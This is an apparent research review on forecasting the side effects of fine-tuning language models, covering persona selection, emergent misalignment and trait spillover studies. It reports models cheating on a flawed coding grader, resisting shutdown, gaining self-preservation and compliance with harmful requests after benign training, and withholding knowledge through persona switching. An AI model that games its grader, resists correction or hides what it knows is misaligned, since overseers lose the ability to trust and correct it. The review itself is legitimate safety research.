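On the persona selection account, the instruction instead changes what the answers imply about the character. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. The two explanations often make the same prediction, because an answer that every persona would give is both unsurprising and uninformative about the persona. Their predictions differ for an answer that every persona would be equally unlikely to give, which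 would be very surprising but contain no evidence about which persona wrote it. Training on such answers could show which explanation is better.

One of Tan's results is hard to reconcile with either. After inoculation, a model trained on insecure code behaved well by default, but the system prompt "You write insecure code" could still make it broadly misaligned. That prompt had not appeared in training and contains no instruction to be malicious. This shouldn't happen if inoculation only left the balance of personas unchanged. The model had evidently learned some misalignment that was tied to certain contexts.

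### A prediction made in advance

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads as bad behaviour does. They cite persona selection as one reason to expect that it does, which counts as a prediction, at least of the direction of the effect.

They also made something close to a trait map. If a model's behaviour depends on broad traits, its scores on different alignment tests should rise and fall together. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is weak but clearly above the range expected by chance (−0.019 to 0.029). One component accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data.

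The team then wrote synthetic conversations designed to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields such as law and education. They trained one model by reinforcement learning with these conversations as 5% of its data, and a second model with the same amount of computing on ordinary data alone. The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

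In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. But its gain on a test of general misalignment based on the work of Betley's team was small and not statistically significant (0.840 to 0.877).

The improvement depended on the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations as in the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. With the original reward, it improved on seven of them, and its refusals on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. The model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only questions that neither model refused, so the extra refusals don't explain the improvement.

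Persona selection would predict this, but the model might instead have learned a general skill, such as checking a claim before making it, that helps with many tests. Its scores also rose by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points on software engineering, which a better character alone wouldn't obviously explain. The study also didn't use its table of correlations to forecast which tests would improve most, so it supports the idea of broad traits more than it supports any particular map of them.

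Marks and colleagues made some riskier predictions. They expect that teaching an assistant to say it doesn't know its system prompt, when it does, will make it more willing to lie in general. Teaching it to say that it can't reveal the prompt should not have this effect. They also suggest that training an assistant to deny having moral status could produce a character that believes it has such status, lies about it and resents its developer. These predictions are more useful for testing the theory because they don't follow from a simple account of transferable skills.

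### How common is emergent misalignment?

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, training on insecure code brought out malicious behavior in both runs for only two of twelve open models, and in one run for three more. If every large base model contains malicious characters, one might expect insecure code to bring them out in every model.

Defenders of the reweighting account can reply that novices write insecure code too, as in the earlier worked example, so training data that are harder to explain innocently should have a stronger effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned. However, their test includes questions about harm and human safety, so part of this result may reflect the trained behaviour itself rather than a wider change of character.

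The timing is harder to explain. In the calculation with Bayes' rule, two examples were enough to make a malicious programmer dominant. DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the strongest effect, had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task after eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples, with no significant misalignment. Misalignment appeared only with further training. Over all the runs that produced it, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task beforehand. They seem to have picked up a narrow habit first and changed character later, which the reweighting formula doesn't describe. (This also suggests a remedy, since developers can often stop training in time.)

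How much one finds also depends on what one measures. Most studies judge a few open-ended answers as aligned or misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce a benchmark called EMERGE that scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 questions. It leaves out questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, the score is

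Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time.

The team fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets. The average score was 0.233, compared with −0.023 for control models trained on harmless answers, nearly always to the same questions. Scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The team suspects that its training method could not reach much of Qwen's unusual architecture. Model size made no clear difference, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. But their correlation came mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion.

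Fine-tuned models that score the same on the usual test can still misbehave in considerably different ways, so fine-tuning on narrow data doesn't always bring out the same misaligned persona. Among pairs with the same misalignment rate on Betley's original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight misbehaviours. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero on those questions, averaged over the eight models, but a score of 0.18 for discrimination.

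A single component accounted for 77.5% of the variation in the eight misbehaviour scores, and all eight rose along it. This could reflect a shared bad persona, but the component may largely measure how easily each model changes under fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues had removed the average differences between datasets but not those between models, and Ministral-3-14B had the highest or second-highest score on every misbehaviour.

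How thoroughly a model learns the trained behaviour seems to explain part of that difference. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their line to four models and used it to predict how far the behaviour would spread in a fifth. The predictions typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. One exception was OLMo-3-7B. After it was trained on advice about extreme sports, far less of its unsafe behaviour carried over to medical questions than in the other models.

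### Which persona did the training change?

OpenAI once rewarded a "nerdy" version of its chatbot for using metaphors about creatures, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where that persona wasn't in use. To explain why some behaviours spread like this and others don't, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that an assistant has a default persona, which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas, which particular prompts bring out. The effects of training should spread widely if it changes the default persona, but not if it changes only a local one.

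To test this, they trained two small assistants, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to mention goblins, shorten their reasoning, flatter users or cheat on coding tests. They repeated each experiment with fifteen different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tunes. For each one, they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state, using the cosine distance between average activations over 10,000 web texts. Prompts that moved them further led to narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. "You are a helpful assistant" stayed close to the default, and behaviour learned under it spread widely.

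An unusual prompt might just be easier for the model to recognise as a special case, which wouldn't require personas. To test for more than a correlation, Zhao and colleagues used ordinary web text to train Qwen to answer under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would by default, then trained it to cheat under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to −0.1, so the cheating was no longer confined to the prompt. The prompt's wording was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. But the extra training had also taught the model to ignore the prompt, and a model that ignores a prompt can't make its behaviour depend on it. The result is therefore compatible with a default persona but doesn't establish one.

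Whatever the mechanism, the context of training affects the size of a side effect, and a base model's trait map contains no information about that context. The distance measure could provide some of this information, but Zhao's team recommends using it only to rank contexts, not to forecast how far a behaviour will spread.

A developer can also deliberately confine a behaviour to the training prompt. Zhao's team added a penalty for any change in how the model answers with no system prompt. Qwen still mentioned goblins 61% of the time under its training prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. The model learned a new habit but kept most of its general character, so a forecast based only on the trait would have been badly wrong.

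Characters that developers train on purpose can also fade when the setting changes. Researchers fine-tuned three small models to adopt characters, such as a sarcastic or a poetic one, then used a classifier to identify the character from the model's writing. The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.09. It scored only 0.29 to 0.55 on emails the same models wrote while working as agents with software tools. Some of each character survived, but a developer who tested only the chat replies would have overestimated how much.

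### Tendencies that no author had

Reinforcement learning is the strongest challenge to the idea that training selects an existing persona. Networks that began with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games to copy, so training alone can produce goal-directed behaviour without an author to imitate. It is unclear how much of this happens when training starts from a language model.

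*The persona selection model* cites mixed evidence. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training text, which suggests that later training mostly draws out existing abilities. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seem to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues are concerned about longer post-training, but their impression, which they did not test by measurement, is that their theory did not become noticeably less useful during 2025, when developers expanded post-training considerably.

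Zhao's team used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with a flawed grader that accepted any test function the model wrote for itself. The model exploited this flaw in 0% of its answers before training and 49.8% afterwards, or 53.6% when the prompt forbade it. Training may still have promoted an existing persona, since plenty of human programmers cheat on tests, but sampling the model's answers to these problems beforehand would have shown no sign of it. Inoculation prompting, which works well in supervised fine-tuning, still left cheating rates of 23% to 45%, depending on the system prompt used in the test. Penalising changes to the default persona reduced the rate to 0.2% or less under every prompt.

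New tendencies might also arise in how a model chooses between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which learns to try one character after another until the user responds. The system as a whole would act as if it wanted to hold the user's attention, even though no single character would want to.

Their other example concerns deception. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, which might make it less honest about other things. Or it could learn to answer questions about the Olympics as Bob, who really doesn't know. Neither persona would then be lying, and a trait map would score both as honest. Only testing the finished system on questions about 2024 would reveal that it was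 withholding something.

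## Forecasting side effects from measured trait spillover

A developer planning a fine-tune wants to forecast which other traits it will change, whether or not persona selection explains those changes. Hunter and colleagues published the most direct test of such forecasts in October 2026. They raised one trait at a time in a model, measured the change in 23 others, and compared the results with several kinds of forecast. None of the forecasts came from a trait map of sampled personas, but the results show how accurate a useful map would have to be.

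### Twenty-four traits and 240 runs

Some of the 24 traits, such as agreeableness, narcissism and spitefulness, come from human psychology. Others matter mainly for AI safety, including power-seeking, self-preservation, compliance with harmful requests, and claiming to be sentient or superintelligent. A few, such as certainty and caring about aesthetics, concern reasoning or taste.

The team used the assistant Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and a larger assistant, Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They had four ways of raising a trait:

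- a system prompt that asks for the trait (used on the two assistants)
- eight example answers in the prompt (used on the two Qwen models)
- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 50 example answers (used on all three models)
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and favours the better ones, with an LLM judge's score for the trait as the reward (used on all three models)

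This makes ten combinations of model and method, or 240 runs across the 24 traits. The training was light. With 50 examples in batches of eight, SFT updated each Qwen model six or seven times. Nemotron needed three passes through the examples because one pass had no measurable effect. GRPO ran for at most 15 steps, each with eight answers to ten questions.

After filtering out questions that measured more than one trait, the researchers generated new ones to replace them.

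They also excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the trained or prompted trait had barely moved. SFT did not raise agreeableness, concern for the user or concern for animals in either assistant, probably because both already scored high on these traits. It also did not raise neuroticism in any of the three models. The SFT results therefore provide little evidence about the side effects of making an assistant kinder, which developers might well want to do.

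### From judge scores to spillover

The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B when the researcher elicits A:

S(A → B) = [L_B(after) − L_B(before)] / σ_B

L_B is the average of the judge's scores for trait B across its test questions, after each score is converted to log-odds. σ_B is the standard deviation of the individual converted scores across the original model and all the versions elicited with the same method. Suppose the average for punitiveness is −2.0 before training on cooperation and −1.1 afterwards, and σ_B is 1.5. The spillover is then 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. A spillover of 1 is large, because the average has moved by a full standard deviation of the individual converted scores.

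Most side effects were much smaller than the intended effect. Across 237 runs (the 216 successful ones, plus 21 in which the team used SFT to lower a trait), the average side effect was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait. The average side effect tended to be larger when the target trait changed more (Spearman correlation 0.45).

### How well each forecast did

Hunter and colleagues tested a forecast of SFT side effects by calculating the Spearman correlation between predicted and observed spillover across all 1,426 trait pairs. The pairs came from 62 successful SFT runs, with 23 other traits in each.

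The last column of the table shows what a correlation of 0.58 means in practice. It estimates what share of the largest tenth of actual increases a developer would find by testing only the tenth of side effects with the highest forecasts. The estimate assumes that forecasts and results follow a joint normal distribution. Testing a random tenth would find 10% on average.

| Forecast based on | Spearman correlation | Largest increases found |
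|---|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other two models | 0.71 | 49% |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base model | 0.67 | 46% |
| A system prompt on the same model | 0.58 | 39% |
| Drift (average effect of training on other traits) | 0.58 | 39% |
| GRPO on the same model | 0.42 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | 0.35 | 25% |
| SFT on neutral data | 0.34 | 24% |
| Human psychology | 0.32 | 23% |
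| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 | 19% |
| The reverse side effect (B to A) | 0.18 | 17% |
| Eight examples in the prompt, assistant | 0.16 | 16% |

Even the best forecast would miss about half of the largest increases. It could help a developer decide what to test first, but it would be a poor reason to skip testing for a dangerous trait. The correlations also pool all the fine-tunes. A developer usually wants to rank the traits within a single fine-tune, and a forecast might do better or worse at that.

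The best forecast requires fine-tuning other models first. This could still save money if small models are a good guide to large ones, but models can differ. Mukherjee and colleagues found one exception, OLMo-3-7B, in which the slope for the spread of unsafe advice from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other four models.

Hunter's team also trained all three models on the same 50 examples for each trait. The models' side effects may have matched because the models associate the same traits with one another, or because the examples contained other traits that all three models learned. The researchers acknowledge that their examples never show one trait by itself. Separating these explanations would require training the models on new sets of examples of the same trait, written by different people or models.

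The result for in-context examples in the base model comes closest to the idea of a trait map. It supports the hypothesis in *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* that a base model's response to examples in a prompt predicts what fine-tuning will do. But the hypothesis concerns models *derived* from the base model, while the correlation of 0.67 is for fine-tuning the base model itself. The published comparisons always prompt and train the same model, so they don't show whether examples given to Qwen3.5-9B-Base predict the side effects of fine-tuning the assistant Qwen3.5-9B, which is the forecast most developers would need. The eight examples also came from the training set, so this forecast draws on the training data as well as the name of the trait.

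### Why a map has to beat drift

Hunter and colleagues forecast the effect of A on B from drift by averaging the changes in B after SFT on every trait except A and B. This forecast contains no information about any connection between A and B, but it did as well as the system prompts and much better than Claude.

A trait map could therefore look accurate without containing useful information about how traits are connected. Suppose every fine-tune lowers concern for the user and leaves honesty unchanged. A map in which most traits correlate negatively with concern for the user, and hardly at all with honesty, would match the results well, even if it were wrong about which fine-tunes lower concern for the user most. The fair test is to subtract drift from the observed changes and check whether the map predicts the remainder. The published correlations are for total spillover, so it is unclear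 how much of the 0.71 or the 0.67 would remain without drift.

Calculating drift this way takes about two dozen fine-tunes of the model. Fine-tuning on neutral data is a control that needs fewer runs. The team did this three times for each model, using datasets built like the others but designed to elicit no particular trait. The resulting changes resembled drift (a correlation of 0.46 across the 24 traits in three models) but were smaller. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, while neutral data raised each by 0.15. Relying on the neutral runs alone would therefore leave much of the drift unaccounted for.

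One neutral run may not be enough either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how a model can pick up another model's preference, such as a favourite animal, from seemingly unrelated data. Even when the data came from a model with no induced preference, the probabilities of naming particular animals fluctuated irregularly during training. The fluctuations were larger for animals with higher initial probabilities, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. The paper recommends comparing every result with the corresponding run on unbiased data.

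In Qwen3.5-9B, the assistant's trait scores drifted towards the base model's. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model's initial score and the assistant's. The correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for the assistant's initial score to account for any general movement towards the middle of the scale. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of what post-training added.

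This suggests that a base model could help forecast side effects without using correlations between traits. A developer could score the assistant and its base version on every trait, and expect fine-tuning to move the assistant's scores part of the way towards the base version's. This requires no trial fine-tunes. But the evidence for it comes from one assistant, and the method can't explain drift in a base model, which has no earlier character to return to.

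A model may also drift because it imitates whichever model wrote its training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers, so a model trained on them may pick up some of Claude's other traits along with the intended one. In an earlier experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, the changes in Llama's traits had a correlation of 0.90 with the trait differences between Qwen and Llama. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 for a Nemotron model, and the Nemotron result was no better than chance. Neutral data are therefore a good control only if they come from the same model as the trait examples.

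### Forecasts from language models and human psychology

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the definitions, questions and scoring guides for all 24 traits, but no results, and asked it to forecast every side effect. They repeated this with ten sets of instructions. Most told Claude to assume a particular theory, for example that training mainly teaches a surface style, or that it moves the assistant's persona along directions learned in pre-training. The correlations between forecast and actual side effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. No theory, including the persona one, did clearly better than letting Claude use its own judgement. Claude made a single set of forecasts for all three models, so they could not reflect differences between the models.

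The team also asked each model to predict its own changes, in three ways. One of these showed the model five training examples for each trait instead of the trait's name. The models predicted the direction of change correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models the related question of whether fine-tuning would increase a given kind of misbehaviour by more than harmless fine-tuning does. The models' predictions about themselves were worse than chance.

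Of the forecasts in Hunter's study, only the one from human psychology works like a trait map. It assumes that training on trait A changes trait B in proportion to how strongly the two correlate in a population, but the population is human and the correlations are partly Claude's estimates. Claude matched each trait to the nearest human one, estimated from published research how strongly each loads on six factors, and calculated the correlations from those loadings.

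The overall correlation was 0.32, but accuracy varied widely between traits. The method predicted changes in narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence fairly well, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.71. The correlation for changes in self-preservation was −0.14, perhaps because Claude had no close human equivalent to work from. The method also missed some large effects. For example, training on certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2 on average, while the forecast was about zero. Nobody has shown that a map of a base model's personas would do better, but it might, because it could include AI characters and measure self-preservation directly.

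### Side effects in one direction only

The reweighting account predicts roughly symmetric side effects, which would make safety testing easier. A developer could train a copy of a model to be spiteful, see which ordinary traits changed along with spite, and be cautious about training those traits in future fine-tunes.

Hunter and colleagues tested this by predicting how training on trait A would change trait B from how training on B had changed A. If training on B had lowered A, they instead used a run that lowered B, where they had one, and reversed the sign. They also left out cases where A was so close to the end of its scale that a lack of change would mean little. The correlation was 0.18 for SFT and 0.56 for GRPO.

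Random variation between SFT runs is unlikely to explain the low figure, because the same SFT on other models predicted the results at 0.71. In the combined SFT results, some pairs of traits were clearly one-sided. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training on spite raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. Training on power-seeking raised spite by only 0.12, and training on narcissism barely changed it.

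The theory may fit GRPO better than SFT because GRPO can only reinforce answers the model has already produced, which is closer to reweighting existing behaviour. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce answers that another model wrote, and these may be unlike anything it would write itself. This explanation is untested. The same LLM judge also gave the GRPO rewards and measured the results, so some of the measured change may reflect answers that judge tends to score highly.

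The side effects of SFT and GRPO had a correlation of only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues take this as a limit of the persona selection model, which they consider "directionally correct" but far from complete. Their conclusion is reasonable for a version of the theory in which side effects depend only on which trait is trained. On the Bayesian account, however, different answers can favour different personas even when they show the same trait, and the two kinds of training used different answers.

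### Three factors, and one trait that fits none

The team also looked for factors behind the side effects. The population here consisted of prompted and trained versions of each model, between 73 and 89 of them, instead of sampled personas. The researchers first subtracted the average spillover for each method, which removes much of the drift, and used the 19 traits closest to human personality. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation:

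| Factor | Traits with the highest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), concern for the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68), concern for animals (0.59) |
| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

The factors were very similar in all three models. Every comparison scored 0.92 or higher on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.58 for the best 5% of shuffled data. Sycophancy is in the first group with narcissism, although flattering a user might seem closer to agreeableness. This may be because sycophancy and narcissism both involve exaggeration.

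However, the three factors depend on combining all the methods. The SFT runs that raised a trait, between 14 and 18 for each model, supported only one or two factors on their own. Self-preservation did not fit any of the three factors, and its highest loading was −0.07. Benign training raised it more often than any other harmful trait, so a compact map based on these factors would leave out the side effect that developers most need to watch for.

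Behavioural factors also did not show up clearly in the team's earlier measurements of how fine-tuning shifts a base model's activations. A component common to all the fine-tunes made up about half the length of each shift, as would be expected from drift. Of the six behavioural factors the team had found by then, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. The other five may each involve several directions, or may appear only when a prompt elicits them.

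### When good traits raise bad ones

Some of the largest side effects came from training that sounds harmless. The following table gives the average change after SFT across the three models. Each effect was positive in every model.

| Trait trained | Trait that rose | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
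| Risk-taking | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spite | +0.56 |

A link between claiming sentience and self-preservation is easy to explain in hindsight, since a character that believes it has experiences has a reason to want to keep existing. The effect of cooperation is harder to explain, because it also lowered agreeableness and concern for the user by 0.52 each, and all four changes are the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Perhaps the examples of cooperation mostly showed someone going along with what another person wanted, which would teach compliance more than kindness.

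Compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B across all the SFT runs, so drift probably accounts for part of the 0.84 increase after training on cooperation. The full increase affects users whatever its cause, but it may not be a good reason to avoid training on cooperation in particular.

Each of these figures also comes from one training run per model. The 24 traits give 552 possible side effects, and the most extreme ones will tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment. Requiring the same sign in all three models guards against some of this, but the models were trained on the same examples, so a chance quirk in the 50 examples of cooperation would affect all three. All the scores come from one LLM judge, GPT-5.6-luna. The main findings are therefore more reliable than any single entry in the table, and it would be worth repeating the cooperation result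 with new examples before building a theory on it.

### A map of values tested against later training

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a map against later fine-tunes. It covers *values*, meaning principles that guide a model's choices, such as refusing to tell white lies. The researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They trained four base models on 49 of these, one value at a time, and measured how training on each one affected all 66. They used both SFT and direct preference optimisation.

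The tests used 11,188 invented situations in which two values recommend different actions. If a is how closely the model followed a value before training and a′ how closely it did afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. G is −1 when the model no longer follows the value at all.

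Liu and colleagues then tested whether they could have predicted these effects before the value training. For each value, a model wrote answers that supported it and answers that opposed it. The team turned these into a vector in several ways, including the persona vector method and a method that used the direction in which training on the answers would push the activations. They predicted that training on one value would strengthen others with similar vectors. Predictions from the best activation-based methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions based only on the values' written descriptions.

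In the steering experiments by Ong's team, cosines explained at most 19% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Cosines seem to predict the side effects of training about as well as those of steering, although the two studies measured different things.

Liu's team also calculated how well any symmetric forecast could do, by correlating each table of effects with a version that averaged the two directions. This ceiling was 0.89. It isn't directly comparable with the weak symmetry that Hunter's team found for SFT, where the correlation between each effect and its reverse was 0.18. If that correlation is c, the ceiling is about √((1 + c) / 2). A ceiling of 0.89 therefore implies a c of roughly 0.58, and Hunter's 0.18 would give a ceiling of 0.77. The results still differ, but by much less than the gap between 0.89 and 0.18. Liu's team used thousands of training examples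 for each value instead of 50, and measured values instead of personality traits, either of which could matter. In both studies, SFT was less symmetric than the other kind of training.

The map also helped predict how well models keep their trained values. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a message that violated one of the values to see whether the model would abandon them. Models held to their values better when the values in the set had similar persona vectors (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no clear effect.

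These results show that measurements made before training can predict some of its side effects. But the map consists of cosines between vectors, so it doesn't show which values occur together across a population of characters. The team also didn't include drift among the five methods it compared. The correlation of 0.45 is lower than the 0.58 for drift in Hunter's experiments, but the traits, models and tests differed, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

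### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have sampled a population of personas from a base model, measured how their traits correlate, and checked those correlations against later fine-tunes. Prompting with in-context examples comes close, because the model continues as the kind of character that would have written them. But each prompt produces characters selected for one trait, so the researcher learns the average change in the other traits, not how they vary together across characters. The central claim of *A Case for Model Persona Research*, that training on some traits in a bundle brings out the rest, therefore lacks its most direct test.

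The experiment would start with a base model that has a released assistant version. The researcher would sample about 2,500 personas, including ordinary narrators, fictional characters and AI systems, and score each one on 24 traits. Ten answers per trait from each persona would give about 600,000 answers to judge. That number is not prohibitive, since Hunter's study would have needed about 870,000 if each of its 237 runs answered all 3,683 test questions.

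It would also help to score some personas from the assistant. Zhou and colleagues found that they could predict the effects of persona descriptions in one assistant better from its own base model than from another assistant. They also found that the patterns they fitted before and after rewording their prompts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once they subtracted the average shared by all the attributes. Two trait maps might likewise agree only about what all traits have in common, so the researcher should remove that part before comparing them and use several wordings of each test.

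Before any fine-tuning, the researcher would publish a forecast for every pair of traits:

change in B = D_B + [Cov(A, B) / Var(A)] × (change in A − D_A)

D_A and D_B are the changes in the two traits after training on neutral data, and the fraction is the regression slope from the map. Suppose neutral training lowers concern for the user by 0.3 and raises risk-taking by 0.1, and the slope of concern on risk-taking is −0.2. If the actual fine-tuning raises risk-taking by 1.5, the forecast for concern is −0.3 − 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.1) = −0.58. About half of this forecast is drift, so only the remaining −0.28 tests the map.

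The fine-tunes would cover each trait in both directions where possible, on both the base model and the assistant, with SFT and with reinforcement learning. Each trait needs at least two sets of examples by different writers, and each set needs at least three runs with different random seeds. For SFT in one direction on one model, this comes to 144 runs, which is manageable if they are as short as Hunter's. The neutral examples should come from the same writers and match the others in length and format. Repeated runs would also show how well one fine-tune predicts an identical one, which limits how accurate any forecast could be.

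The main result would be the correlation between the map's forecasts and the observed changes, after subtracting drift from both. The researcher should calculate it separately for each trained trait, because a developer would use the ranking of side effects for a single trained trait, and compare it with the correlations for forecasts from system prompts, in-context examples and other models' fine-tunes. To estimate the margin of error, the researcher should resample whole traits, because the 552 pairs involve only 24 traits and are far from independent.

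Cooperation would be an especially useful trait to test. If cooperative personas in the base model also tend to comply with harmful requests, the map would have predicted a side effect that is the opposite of what human psychology suggests. If they don't, but training on new examples of cooperation still makes models more compliant, the cause must lie in the training process or in what the examples have in common, and a map of the base model would not have predicted the side effect.

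## Forecasting side effects from the planned training data

A trait map gives the same forecast for every set of cooperative answers, whether the people in them share credit or mostly do as they are told. A developer who has the training examples can make a more specific forecast by running them through the model before fine-tuning it and measuring how they differ from what the model would write itself.

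*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent case where such a forecast might have helped. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset about business skills. After the model's release, the dataset turned out to have made it more dishonest.

### What readers can tell from the examples

The easiest way to forecast side effects is to read the training data. Ye and colleagues tested this on 64 datasets that each make a small model more likely to show at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or writing as if it were the 19th century. Machine learning researchers read some of the examples and chose the behaviour they expected. In 63% of trials, they chose one that the dataset did produce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets produce several of the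 eight behaviours. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%.

The 86% overstates forecasting skill, because two-thirds of the datasets made the fine-tuned model more likely to resist shutdown and GPT-5.6 often gave that answer. Anyone who gave it every time would have beaten the researchers. As with drift, a forecaster can score well by predicting what most fine-tunes do. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour for which they had selected each dataset, GPT-5.6 was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, with 12.5% expected by chance. GPT-5.6 was therefore getting information from the text, but it still missed many side effects.

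The wider collection has 6,575 datasets, and 72% of them had the expected effect in all five other models that the team tried, which suggests that side effects depend largely on the data. The share was only 53% for datasets whose effect none of three language models had predicted, so the most surprising effects are also the least consistent across models. Some effects did not recur even when the team fine-tuned the same model again on the same dataset, and no forecast from the data alone could predict that. Chen and colleagues, who built the *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark from datasets of 1,000 examples, also conclude that forecasts must improve before developers can rely on them to choose training data.

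### Projection difference

Runjin Chen's team, which introduced persona vectors, proposed a measurement that uses the model's activations as well as the text. The developer extracts a persona vector from the original model, then compares each training answer with the answer that the model itself gives to the same prompt. If x_i is a prompt, y_i the training answer and ŷ_i the model's own answer, the *projection difference* is

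(1/n) Σ [h(x_i, y_i) − h(x_i, ŷ_i)] · v̂

where h is the average activation over an answer, v̂ is the persona vector scaled to a length of 1, and n is the number of prompts. The dot product with v̂ is called a projection, and measures how far an activation lies in the direction of the trait.

The following projections on a sycophancy vector are invented.

| User's question | Training answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
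|---|---|---|---|
| Will my business plan work? | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Is my complaint reasonable? | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Do you like my poem? | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 7.3 | 5.3 | 2 |

The answer about the poem is the most sycophantic of the three. But the model already flatters poets, so training on this example should change the model little. A developer who looked only at the training answers would remove the poem example first, although the business plan example is more likely to cause side effects.

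Comparing the data with the model's own answers should also capture the part of the drift that comes from picking up traits of whichever model wrote the training data. It would not capture changes that fine-tuning causes regardless of the data.

The developer can use projection differences to compare two datasets or to find the examples that push hardest towards a trait, but needs the results of earlier fine-tunes to convert a difference of, say, 2 into an expected change in behaviour. Projections onto different trait vectors also have different spreads, so the developer should standardise them before comparing traits.

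A good vector doesn't guarantee a useful screen. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors, mostly for malicious traits, to compare two ways of teaching a model the same false facts. In tests on new examples, the vectors separated the presence of a trait from its absence perfectly. Yet only sycophancy distinguished the two datasets for every fact, and the paper considers it the hardest of the traits to interpret as a sign of misalignment. It also points out that such a screen can't flag a trait that nobody thought to include. (This test compared two datasets with each other, not with the model's own answers.)

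### Which questions bring out the change

Fine-tuning may change a model much more on some questions than on others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which ones. They ran the training prompts through the original model, averaged the activations, and measured how far each test prompt was from that average:

distance = 1 − cos(h(x), h̄_train)

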